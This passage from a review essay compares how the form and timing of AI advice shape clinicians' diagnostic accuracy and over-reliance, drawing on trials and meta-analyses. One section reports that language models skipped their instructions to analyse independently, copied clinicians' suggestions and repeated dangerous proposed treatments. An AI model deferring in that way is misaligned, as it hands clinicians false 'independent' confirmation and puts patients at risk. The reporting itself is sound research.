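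The idea of adaptation came from an earlier study by the same group. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training) to think aloud while treating four of the same six patients with different kinds of AI output. When the AI recommended a second vasopressor for Deborah, several fellows agreed that she might eventually need one but first wanted to see how she responded to fluids. Others rejected a recommendation and worked out why. One fellow disagreed with advice to withhold vasopressors from a woman with liver disease and, while explaining why, arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by the liver disease, which supported giving vasopressors.

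The fellows seldom simply accepted advice that contradicted their own assessment, but merely naming a treatment could change what they considered. Every version of the AI's output for one patient, Richard Sullivan, mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw AI output for him, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI output considered them. A list can have this benefit too, since it names more treatments, but the benefit depends on whether those treatments are plausible. One fellow complained about having to look at options that no reasonable doctor would choose.

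### Did the physicians reconsider or just move closer?

In the larger experiment, physicians who saw the single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, which suggests that some physicians over-relied on the AI.

When the advice was poor, the share of decisions in which physicians chose a plan adjacent to the AI's rose from 25.5% without the recommendation to 38.8% with it. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, probably because physicians who would have come close to the AI's plan now chose the plan itself. The contrast between good and poor advice was highly significant. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans farther away (odds ratio 48.4, interval 13.6 to 172.6).

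This fits the idea of adaptation, but Sivaraman and colleagues added the analysis after collecting the data, to explain a result they already knew. The rise in adjacent plans under poor advice, which would be the adaptation, could also be due to chance (p = 0.09). Much of the contrast between poor and good advice comes from the fall in adjacent plans under good advice, which is ordinary acceptance.

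The huge odds ratio also reflects the cases as much as the physicians. When the AI was wrong, the best plan was usually one step away from its recommendation, and moving towards a near miss improves a decision that started far off. If the AI had recommended a litre of fluid because of a wrong entry in the record, and the patient needed a diuretic, moving towards its advice would have made the physician's plan worse. Six cases are too few to show how often real errors in sepsis care are near misses.

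The choices also don't show what the physicians were thinking. Some may simply have compromised between their own judgment and the AI's, like the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment. The physicians' own reports modestly support the idea that they reconsidered their plans. Those who saw the single recommendation were more likely to say that it made them second-guess their plan, but they were also more likely to say that it gave them their initial plan, which sounds more like reliance. In free-text comments, seven of 158 respondents wrote that the AI had led them to think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had seen the single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

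The lists produced a different pattern. Physicians who saw Options to Consider became more likely to choose a listed plan whether the list was good or poor. With poor lists, the share rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. This is over-reliance, which suggestions are supposed to prevent. Six participants, five of them in this group, described confusion or discomfort when the AI suggested conflicting plans. One called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

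Options to Avoid had little influence when it was right, because few physicians would have chosen the dangerous plans anyway. When it warned against a good plan, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so a warning can mislead without recommending anything. In their comments, 23 physicians in this group said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

### Limits of the sepsis experiment

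Sivaraman and colleagues had registered a different main analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings instead of counting optimal choices. They changed it because they thought the result would be easier to interpret. In the registered analysis, Recommended Treatment still beat Options to Avoid, but the difference was barely significant (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.049), and again no other comparison was significant. The evidence for even the clearest finding is therefore weaker than it appears from the main analysis.

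Another analysis counted any plan that was the best available or rated at least 6. After adjustment for the quality of the advice, the single recommendation did significantly better than Options to Consider, Options to Avoid and unaided decisions. The adjustment is reasonable because the three forms of advice were not equally good in each case, but the other analyses of the same data showed no advantage for the single recommendation over the list or over no advice.

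The researchers chose difficult cases, so the results may not hold for ordinary sepsis, where guidelines determine much of the treatment. They measured quality by five experts' opinions rather than by patient survival. Most participants were academic physicians, and the median time per case was 106 seconds.

The wording of the single recommendation also matters. Physicians read that the AI had found a plan "you may want to consider". This is the mildest kind of directive, and its politeness may have encouraged them to adapt the plan. The experiment did not test how they would have responded to an instruction such as "Give no fluid now", or to an order form with the AI's plan already filled in.

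### One painkiller or several

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 402 primary care physicians in the United States read two written cases, each with an existing plan and either one alternative or several. Physicians chose an alternative over the existing plan in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one alternative, and in 62.1% when they saw two or more (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.09 to 3.30).

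The larger effect came from a case in which a patient with back pain asked for another three days of oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician began to order it, an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. If the alert named one such drug, 30.5% of physicians switched. If it named two, three or four, the shares were 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2%. In the other case, the physician could refer a patient with hip arthritis to a surgeon, with or without also trying a new anti-inflammatory drug. The share of physicians who chose to add a drug was 57.5% when they were shown one and 67.8% when they were shown two.

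Some increase would occur even if physicians chose at random. They would pick an alternative over the existing plan half the time with one alternative, two thirds of the time with two, and 80% of the time with four. But in the back-pain case the share stopped rising after two alternatives, so random choice through inattention is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have sorted the options into anti-inflammatory drugs and everything else, and taken the larger group as an implicit recommendation. They cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when the order form grouped those treatments on one line and listed the preferred ones separately.

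In the trial, women made up 58% of the group that saw one alternative and 41% of the group that saw several, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce. The main analysis did not adjust for it. This imbalance alone is unlikely to explain the large effect in the back-pain case, but the smaller effect in the arthritis case is less certain.

Altinger's result contradicts a well-known one. In *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir gave family physicians a similar case about arthritis of the hip. When one drug was available, 47% chose to start it, but when two were available, only 28% chose either. They concluded that the difficulty of deciding between the drugs led some physicians to start neither. Collins, one of Altinger's co-authors, notes in *More options, more action* (2025) that Redelmeier and Shafir found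 similar effects among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding on surgery, and that other papers had cited their work 622 times.

The 1995 result is not reliable enough to be a good argument for single recommendations. Altinger and colleagues report that Roswarski and Murray could not reproduce it in 2006, and that their own updated version of the original arthritis case gave the opposite result. They suggest that stricter methods or physicians' greater familiarity with arthritis treatment might explain the difference.

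Neither trial involved AI or measured joint accuracy or over-reliance. Altinger and colleagues designed their cases so that the existing plan and every alternative were reasonable, and they told participants that there was no single right answer. Their trial shows that offering several options can lead more physicians to change the existing plan, but not whether those physicians would have noticed a bad option on the list.

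### Probabilities for seven skin diagnoses

An older experiment on skin cancer tested several forms of output from the same AI. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and Rinner, with colleagues in several countries, asked 302 people, more than half of them dermatologists, to assign images of pigmented skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses. Participants answered once without help and again with one of these displays:

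- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images from a database, with their known diagnoses

The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but the other two AI displays did not improve it. The probability of malignancy, which is close to a descriptive flag, could not help participants choose among several malignant diagnoses or among several benign ones. The similar images contained more information, but participants had to work out the diagnosis themselves. They took an average of 16.5 seconds with the images and 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and they looked at fewer images over time.

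Showing participants seven probabilities worked much like giving them a single recommendation, because those who changed their answer almost always changed it to the diagnosis with the highest probability. Participants who kept an answer that differed from the AI's top-ranked diagnosis had usually chosen the one ranked second or third. The ranking may have reassured them that their answer was plausible.

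Participants could still be misled when they saw a list. In a follow-up with 155 participants, Tschandl and Rinner altered some of the probabilities so that a wrong diagnosis came first. The median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5 percentage points with the ordinary output to a loss of 6.3 points with the altered output, and experts were susceptible too. Everyone saw the same format, so the follow-up cannot show whether a single named diagnosis would have misled them more. Later experiments don't settle this either. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, shows that the format varied from study to study, with some using the top three diagnoses, for example. A difference between their results could therefore come from the AI, the participants or the images rather than the format.

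### Lists that agree and lists that conflict

The experiments differed in how much their options agreed with one another. All the drugs in Altinger's back-pain alert were anti-inflammatories with similar risks and benefits, so a physician who saw four of them was in effect advised to try an anti-inflammatory before the opioid, with only a minor choice left among the four. The skin cancer display named seven different diagnoses, but the probabilities usually made one stand out. In the sepsis experiment, the options could contradict each other, which left the physician to resolve the conflict even if that was what they wanted help with. This difference would explain why several options helped in the first two experiments and not in the third, though none of the researchers varied how much the options agreed. The 1995 result does not fit this explanation, since Redelmeier and Shafir also offered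 two similar drugs.

The experiments also measured success differently. Altinger and colleagues counted any move away from the existing plan, while Sivaraman and colleagues counted only the plans that experts rated highest. A list that leads more doctors to change the plan improves care if the existing plan is poor, as it often is when patients with back pain receive opioids, but does harm if the existing plan is right.

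FDA's distinction between showing one option and showing several is therefore a poor guide to accuracy for a maker deciding how to display an AI's output. A list of similar drugs can influence users as strongly as a single recommendation, and a ranked list can have the same effect as a single recommendation if users look only at the top option. In the sepsis experiment, the list did give physicians a real choice, but they still followed it when it was poor, and they chose the best treatment about as often as physicians without AI.

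## Experiments on when advice appears and how it is checked

Designers can try to reduce over-reliance without changing the advice itself, by changing when clinicians see it or what they must do before acting on it. In an AI-first workflow, clinicians see the advice before they have formed a view. In an AI-second workflow, they record their own answer, see the AI's, and then decide whether to change theirs. The experiments support the AI-second workflow less than one might expect, although researchers often recommend it as a defence against wrong advice.

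### Making people commit to an answer first

The AI-second workflow is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think about a decision before they can adopt the computer's answer. It is meant to prevent anchoring, since a doctor who has seen a proposed diagnosis may look mainly for signs that fit it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs on a task about nutritional choices. According to *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people over-relied on the AI less with these designs than when its explanations were on the screen from the start. The 2021 study combined the results for different designs, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

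Radiologists had the same problem with older software that marks suspicious areas on scans. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes research in which poorly performing software made mammogram readings worse when its marks were visible from the start. In another study it describes, radiologists who saw the marks from the start read faster but detected fewer abnormalities than they did without software.

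Cognitive forcing has drawbacks. Clinicians have to work through every case themselves, including the many that the AI would have got right, and a busy doctor may resent a step that rarely changes her mind. People who have committed to an answer may also stick to it despite correct advice. The German dermatologists in Küper's experiment answered first and then rejected 90% of the advice that would have corrected them.

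### Advice on request and advice after a disagreement

Kokje and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in a non-clinical task. Online participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 participants saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest.

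Participants asked for the answer only 26.5% of the time, and their overall accuracy was about the same whether it appeared automatically or on request. When they did not ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed some of its correct answers. They followed the AI more readily when they asked for its answer than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Making the advice optional therefore did not reduce over-reliance when participants looked at it. This fits Qazi's first trial, in which wrong recommendations misled physicians who could choose whether to open them.

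In another experiment, 86 participants gave their own answer first and saw the AI's only if the two disagreed. They could then change their mind. The published shares of each type of decision imply these results:

| | AI's answer visible from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right (*c*) | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (*w*) | 71.7% | 62.4% |
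| Joint accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance, but participants who answered first did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what cognitive forcing is meant to do. On these figures, the disagreement design gives higher joint accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 85% of the time.

The loss had two sources. When the AI was wrong, participants' first answers matched its mistake in about a quarter of cases, so no disagreement prompted them to reconsider. When participants were right and the AI contradicted them, they gave up the right answer 16% of the time. Kokje and colleagues count only these abandoned answers as over-reliance. By that count, over-reliance fell from 2.1% to 0.9% of all decisions, which makes the design look protective. Including the mistakes that participants shared with the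 AI raises the 0.9% figure to 2.8%.

Like Küper's dermatologists, participants in the face-matching task answered before seeing the advice, yet they accepted about 59% of the advice that would have corrected them. Answering first therefore cannot by itself explain why the dermatologists ignored so much good advice. Their expertise, or their opinion of the AI, probably mattered more.

### A trial of AI as first or second opinion

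*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared the two workflows with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. For each vignette, they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders scored the answers without knowing which workflow had produced them.

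The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a clinician. It offered five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, more than the physicians had to give, in order to broaden their thinking. The two workflows then ran as follows:

- In the AI-first workflow, the physician pasted the case into the system, read the AI's analysis and wrote her own answers.
- In the AI-second workflow, she wrote her answers using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. She then pasted the case and her answers into the system, read its analysis and had to keep or revise what she had written.

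In both workflows, the system could also produce a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own and giving a short critique of each. The table was optional in the AI-first workflow but was supposed to appear automatically in the other.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI-second workflow | 82% |
| AI-first workflow | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

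The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the first answers of physicians in the AI-second workflow. Some of their seven-point gain may therefore come from taking a second look at the case rather than from the advice. The AI's median score was 89.5%, which the trial's summary rounds to 90%. Neither workflow differed significantly from the AI alone.

The three-point difference between the workflows was not statistically significant either (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Physicians in the AI-first workflow scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. This was a secondary result, and its statistical test, unlike the one for the overall score, did not account for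 several answers coming from the same physician, so the interval is probably too narrow.

An advantage for the AI-first workflow would not be surprising, because the AI scored well above the unaided physicians and the researchers planted no errors. Any arrangement that made physicians follow the AI more was therefore likely to raise their scores. The trial provides little evidence about how either workflow would perform with an AI that was often wrong. It does provide some information about harm, since in the AI-second workflow physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and rose in 52.

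The extra step took little time. Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case in the AI-second workflow and 631 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to about a minute and a half. Nearly all participants in both groups said they enjoyed using the system, although physicians who volunteer for a study of AI are likely to view it more favourably than their colleagues do.

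An earlier trial with the same vignettes had found no significant benefit from giving physicians an ordinary version of GPT-4. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the redesigned system, because the AI's own accuracy was similar in both trials. That is plausible, but the physicians also differed in their experience with AI. About a third in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

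### Clinicians who influence the AI's second opinion

Everett and colleagues unexpectedly found that when the AI gave its opinion second, it often did not follow its instructions to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, when the AI had received the physician's three diagnoses, its analysis contained all three 48% of the time. When it had analysed the same vignettes without any physician's answers, the overlap was complete in only 3% of cases.

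This undermines the reason for consulting the AI. Suppose a doctor suspects heart failure in a patient who has pneumonia and types her suspicion below the case. If heart failure then appears near the top of the AI's list, she may take it as independent confirmation, when the AI ranked it there partly because she suggested it. The doctor and the AI become more likely to be wrong about the same patients, which lowers the maximum accuracy they can reach together.

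Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first with the case alone and then with a clinician's notes added. Some notes came with an expert list of diagnoses that included the right one. Others imitated an inexperienced clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed next steps that could harm the patient.

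With the expert notes, the models included the right diagnosis in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Part of this gain must come from copying, since the notes contained the answer. With the misleading notes, they included it 5.4 points less often. The size of this drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

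GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the proposed steps that expert raters had judged most serious because they might lead to death. Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%. No clinicians revised their decisions in these simulations, so Lopez and colleagues could not measure how much the distorted second opinions would have harmed joint accuracy.

Lopez and colleagues found that explicitly telling the model the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes in the three models they tested this on, while keeping the benefit of expert notes. A more direct remedy would be to have the software finish the AI's analysis before it receives the clinician's answer, and hide that analysis until she has committed to her answer. The two opinions would then be independent. Everett's trial did not test this arrangement, so its AI-second result may understate what a well-designed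 version could achieve.

### Four kinds of explanation for skin diagnoses

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 also examined the order of advice. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. In one, 623 lay people judged whether moles were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Everyone saw 12 images, and the AI was right for about ten of them.

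The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. The simplest showed the AI's prediction and confidence. Each of the others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction either before or after giving their own answer. Those who saw it first then reconsidered each case with the prediction hidden, so that both groups decided twice.

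For lay people, the change in accuracy depended on the explanation:

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

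The written explanation made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the simplest display, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so by the formula for joint accuracy it would help if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The displays did not differ statistically significantly in overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation gives readers a complete story, while they have to interpret a heat map or a set of images themselves.

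Physicians responded differently. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the simplest display and 17.7 points with the written explanation. This difference could be due to chance, so it is too early to conclude that clinicians do best with no explanation, as Zewe suggests in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

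Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to another suggested by the AI would not lower it. The lay people started at 69.7% on an easier task, so their accuracy could fall much further.

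The same difficulty affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Suppose a physician ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly. If the AI was wrong about two of her cases, she would miss both 78% of the time and could count as deferential without having followed any advice. This may also explain why deferential physicians seemed less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

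Xu and colleagues made a more informative comparison by giving 320 medical students the same images as the physicians. A larger share of the students were deferential. Their more limited knowledge of skin disease could also explain some of this difference, but the result agrees with the experiments on mammograms and brain scans, in which inexperienced readers followed wrong advice more often.

### Does seeing the AI first make people more deferential?

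Seeing the AI's prediction first made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either of Xu's experiments. The estimated difference was half a percentage point among lay people and two points among physicians, and both intervals included zero. Seeing the prediction first did seem to affect which participants answered correctly when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

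Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that received written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a weak point in physicians' ability to catch the AI's errors. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to three or four physicians. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but not enough to decide how a hospital should arrange its screens.

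Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their findings are compatible with order changing the mix of errors but leaving the total about the same. If seeing the AI's diagnosis first raises *c* and lowers *w*, the two effects could cancel out when the AI is right about 80% of the time, as it was in their study. Hospitals would then have more reason to have clinicians diagnose first when the AI is less reliable. The face-matching experiment suggests the opposite, but its participants saw the AI's answer only after a disagreement, which may have made it feel like a correction.

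### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

Designers can keep the order the same and tell clinicians how much to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of this approach by Qazi's group, with 72 physicians trained in using language models. They diagnosed patients in six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

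Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two signals. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give them a realistic expectation of the system overall. The second combined a numerical accuracy rating for the specific case with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

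The 7.6-point gain is an average over vignettes with right and wrong advice, and the gain may have differed greatly between the two. If the signals helped only with the three wrong recommendations, the gain on those vignettes was about 15 points. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten was wrong, the average gain would then be about 1.5 points. If a favourable light also made physicians more willing to accept right advice, the signals would still help when errors were rare. If a light made physicians doubt right advice, it would lower their accuracy on those cases, and the average gain in the experiment could still have been 7.6 points.

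Physicians in the second group also received more information, since the rating was in effect a second opinion from three other models. Some may have looked harder at cases with a low rating, as the researchers intended. Others may have followed the rating without checking the case themselves. If so, they relied on four AI models instead of one, which is an improvement only when the other three can detect the first one's mistake.

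The models could probably detect the errors in this trial because the researchers had inserted them, rather than ChatGPT making them itself. Real errors may be harder to detect this way. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so a misleading case could lead all four to the same wrong answer, and the physician would see a wrong recommendation with a reassuring light beside it. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the case-specific rating together, so their separate effects are unknown.

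General warnings seem to have less effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammograms with AI suggestions that they could open by clicking a button. Some first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, some watched one about its promise, and others watched both or neither. About 27% of the suggestions were wrong, and radiologists tended to follow them regardless of which videos they had seen. Heat maps and numerical details about each case also had little effect, much as highlighting on the X-rays in Jabbour's experiment did not help clinicians spot a biased model.

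In another of Kokje's experiments, participants could see the AI's similarity score for the two faces, on a scale up to 100%. The score did not improve their overall accuracy, whether it appeared automatically or on request. Participants who requested it were less likely to follow the AI, even when the AI was right. A useful signal has to help clinicians tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and they have to understand what it measures.

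Confidence that better matches accuracy could be valuable even if accuracy stays the same. Xu and colleagues found that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they saw written explanations than when they worked without AI (correlations of 0.49 and 0.08). A physician who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague or order another test, neither of which was possible in the experiment.

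### Timing compared with wording

None of these experiments varied both the timing and the wording of the same advice, so ranking the two requires comparing results from different tasks. On present evidence, timing alone does not matter more than wording. Changing the order moved overall accuracy by three points or less in the trials by Everett and Xu, and both results were compatible with no effect. In the crisis-line experiment, clinicians followed the biased model much less often when it gave a flag instead of a recommendation, but the experiment did not measure accuracy.

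The case for better checking is stronger, at least when the check supplies new information. Scores rose in the nudge trial even though the recommendation and its wording stayed the same, apparently because physicians had another source to check the recommendation against. Committing to an answer first can preserve the clinician's own opinion, but it supplies no new information about the patient or the AI. If the AI disagrees with her, she still has to decide which opinion is right.

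The effects of timing and wording may also depend on each other. A single recommendation that arrives after the clinician has decided, as often happened in the trauma experiment, can only confirm or challenge her decision, whereas the same recommendation given at the start may become her plan. To test this, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see a suggestion or a directive, before or after giving their own answer, with the AI's analysis fixed in advance. They would also need a group without AI and enough wrong advice to estimate *w*.

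Such a trial would have to be large. Everett and colleagues estimated that they needed 225 completed cases to detect a ten-point difference between workflows. Detecting a three-point difference would take roughly 11 times as many, or about 2,500 cases. That would require about 700 physicians if each completed as many cases as their participants did.

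## Whether clinician-AI teams beat either alone

The form and timing of advice affect how much clinicians follow an AI. Whether they should follow it more depends on how well the clinician and the AI would each perform alone. Reports often merge two comparisons. The first compares clinicians who have AI advice with clinicians who don't, and shows whether the AI helps. The second compares assisted clinicians with either the clinician or the AI alone, whichever performs better. To show complementarity, the assisted clinicians must outperform both.

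*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams. But researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task, and they defined effectiveness inconsistently, so "benefit" could mean different things in different studies.

### Catching errors and spoiling right answers

A clinician gains on the AI when it is wrong and she decides correctly, and falls behind it when it is right and she does not. With the symbols used earlier, the difference between joint accuracy and the AI's own accuracy is:

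*T* − *a* = (1 − *a*)·*w* − *a*·(1 − *c*)

The invented sepsis doctors use an AI that is right 90% of the time. With a directive, they decide correctly in 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong, which adds 4 points to the AI's accuracy, and incorrectly in 8% of the cases it gets right, which subtracts 7.2. Their accuracy is 86.8%, compared with 78% unaided and 90% for the AI alone. The softer form adds 5.5 points and subtracts 12.6. If the doctors' response rates stayed the same, they would beat the AI only when it was right less than about 83% of the time with the directive, or 80% with the softer form.

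A more accurate AI is harder for a clinician-AI team to beat, because doctors have fewer errors to catch and more right answers they could wrongly reject. If the AI were right 97% of the time, doctors given the directive would be right 90.4% of the time. Their patients would be better off than before, but the doctors would be further behind the AI.

### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from many fields and, according to Medical Economics, at least 20 were in medicine.

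The meta-analysis reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. People with AI scored 0.64 above people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone (interval 0.07 to 0.39 below). If scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, these gaps would be about 9.6 and 3.5 points.

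The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI but 0.74 above people alone. Adding an AI therefore improved on people's own performance in both cases, but the combination was better than the AI alone only when people were the stronger of the two. Very roughly, people working with a better AI seem to have closed a little over half of the gap between themselves and the AI.

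Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One suggested explanation is that people who are better at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation could account for some of the difference. Someone who knows birds already has the right answer in many of the cases the AI gets wrong, and only has to keep it. The poor result for hotel reviews could also have been better. If people and the AI had made independent errors, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given about 88% accuracy.

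In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the evidence is mostly about advice that people could refuse. Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference to performance. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in the comparison with the better party to real differences between experiments rather than to chance, so the average is little help in predicting how any particular hospital system will perform. Using the higher of two measured scores as the standard also slightly exaggerates the loss, because that score tends to be inflated by chance.

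HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies, which similarly found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair rarely achieves full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgment first. Everett's trial likewise found a small advantage for the AI-first workflow. The 52 studies differed in other ways too, so the order may not be the cause.

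### Physicians with language models

Later meta-analyses focus on language models and mostly address whether the AI helps. One that Stefan Feuerriegel co-wrote covers 15 studies up to June 2025, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians diagnosed more accurately with a language model than without one (*g* = 0.20, interval 0.12 to 0.29). This gain is less than a third of what Vaccaro and colleagues found for people in general, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Both residents and fully trained physicians benefited, though the size of the benefit varied substantially.

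Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, report that two more meta-analyses, both published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, found an average advantage for assisted clinicians on several measures of diagnosis. The effects varied by model, study design and type of case. The risks of bias in the underlying studies and of publication bias were both substantial. If researchers publish successful trials more readily than failures, the true average gain is smaller than the pooled estimate.

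The individual trials show why an average is hard to interpret. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 with conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The physicians had an hour to complete up to six vignettes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, and epocrates, a medical reference service, puts GPT-4's median at 92%.

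This result became the best-known evidence that physicians fail to use good advice, but the comparison was not quite fair to them. The researchers carefully wrote the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own. Many physicians may therefore never have seen the answers that scored 92%, in which case their lower scores don't show that they under-relied on those answers. The AI's score also came from only six vignettes, and the confidence interval for its 16-point advantage ran from 2 to 30 points.

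In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh's group studied management, meaning decisions about a patient's care rather than diagnosis. The 92 physicians worked through five vignettes. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* presents this as a success for collaboration, which is true compared with unaided physicians. But the trial did not show complementarity, because physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone.

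The gain was much larger, at 27.5 points after adjustment, among the physicians trained to use AI in Qazi's separate trial of unaltered GPT-4o. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the assisted physicians (interval 5.5 to 17.5).

| Trial | Model | Assisted compared with unaided | Assisted compared with AI alone |
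|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnosis | GPT-4 | +2 points, could be chance | About −16 points (medians) |
| Goh 2025, management | GPT-4 | +6.5 points | −0.9 points, could be chance |
| Qazi's group, diagnosis | GPT-4o | +27.5 points | −11.5 points |

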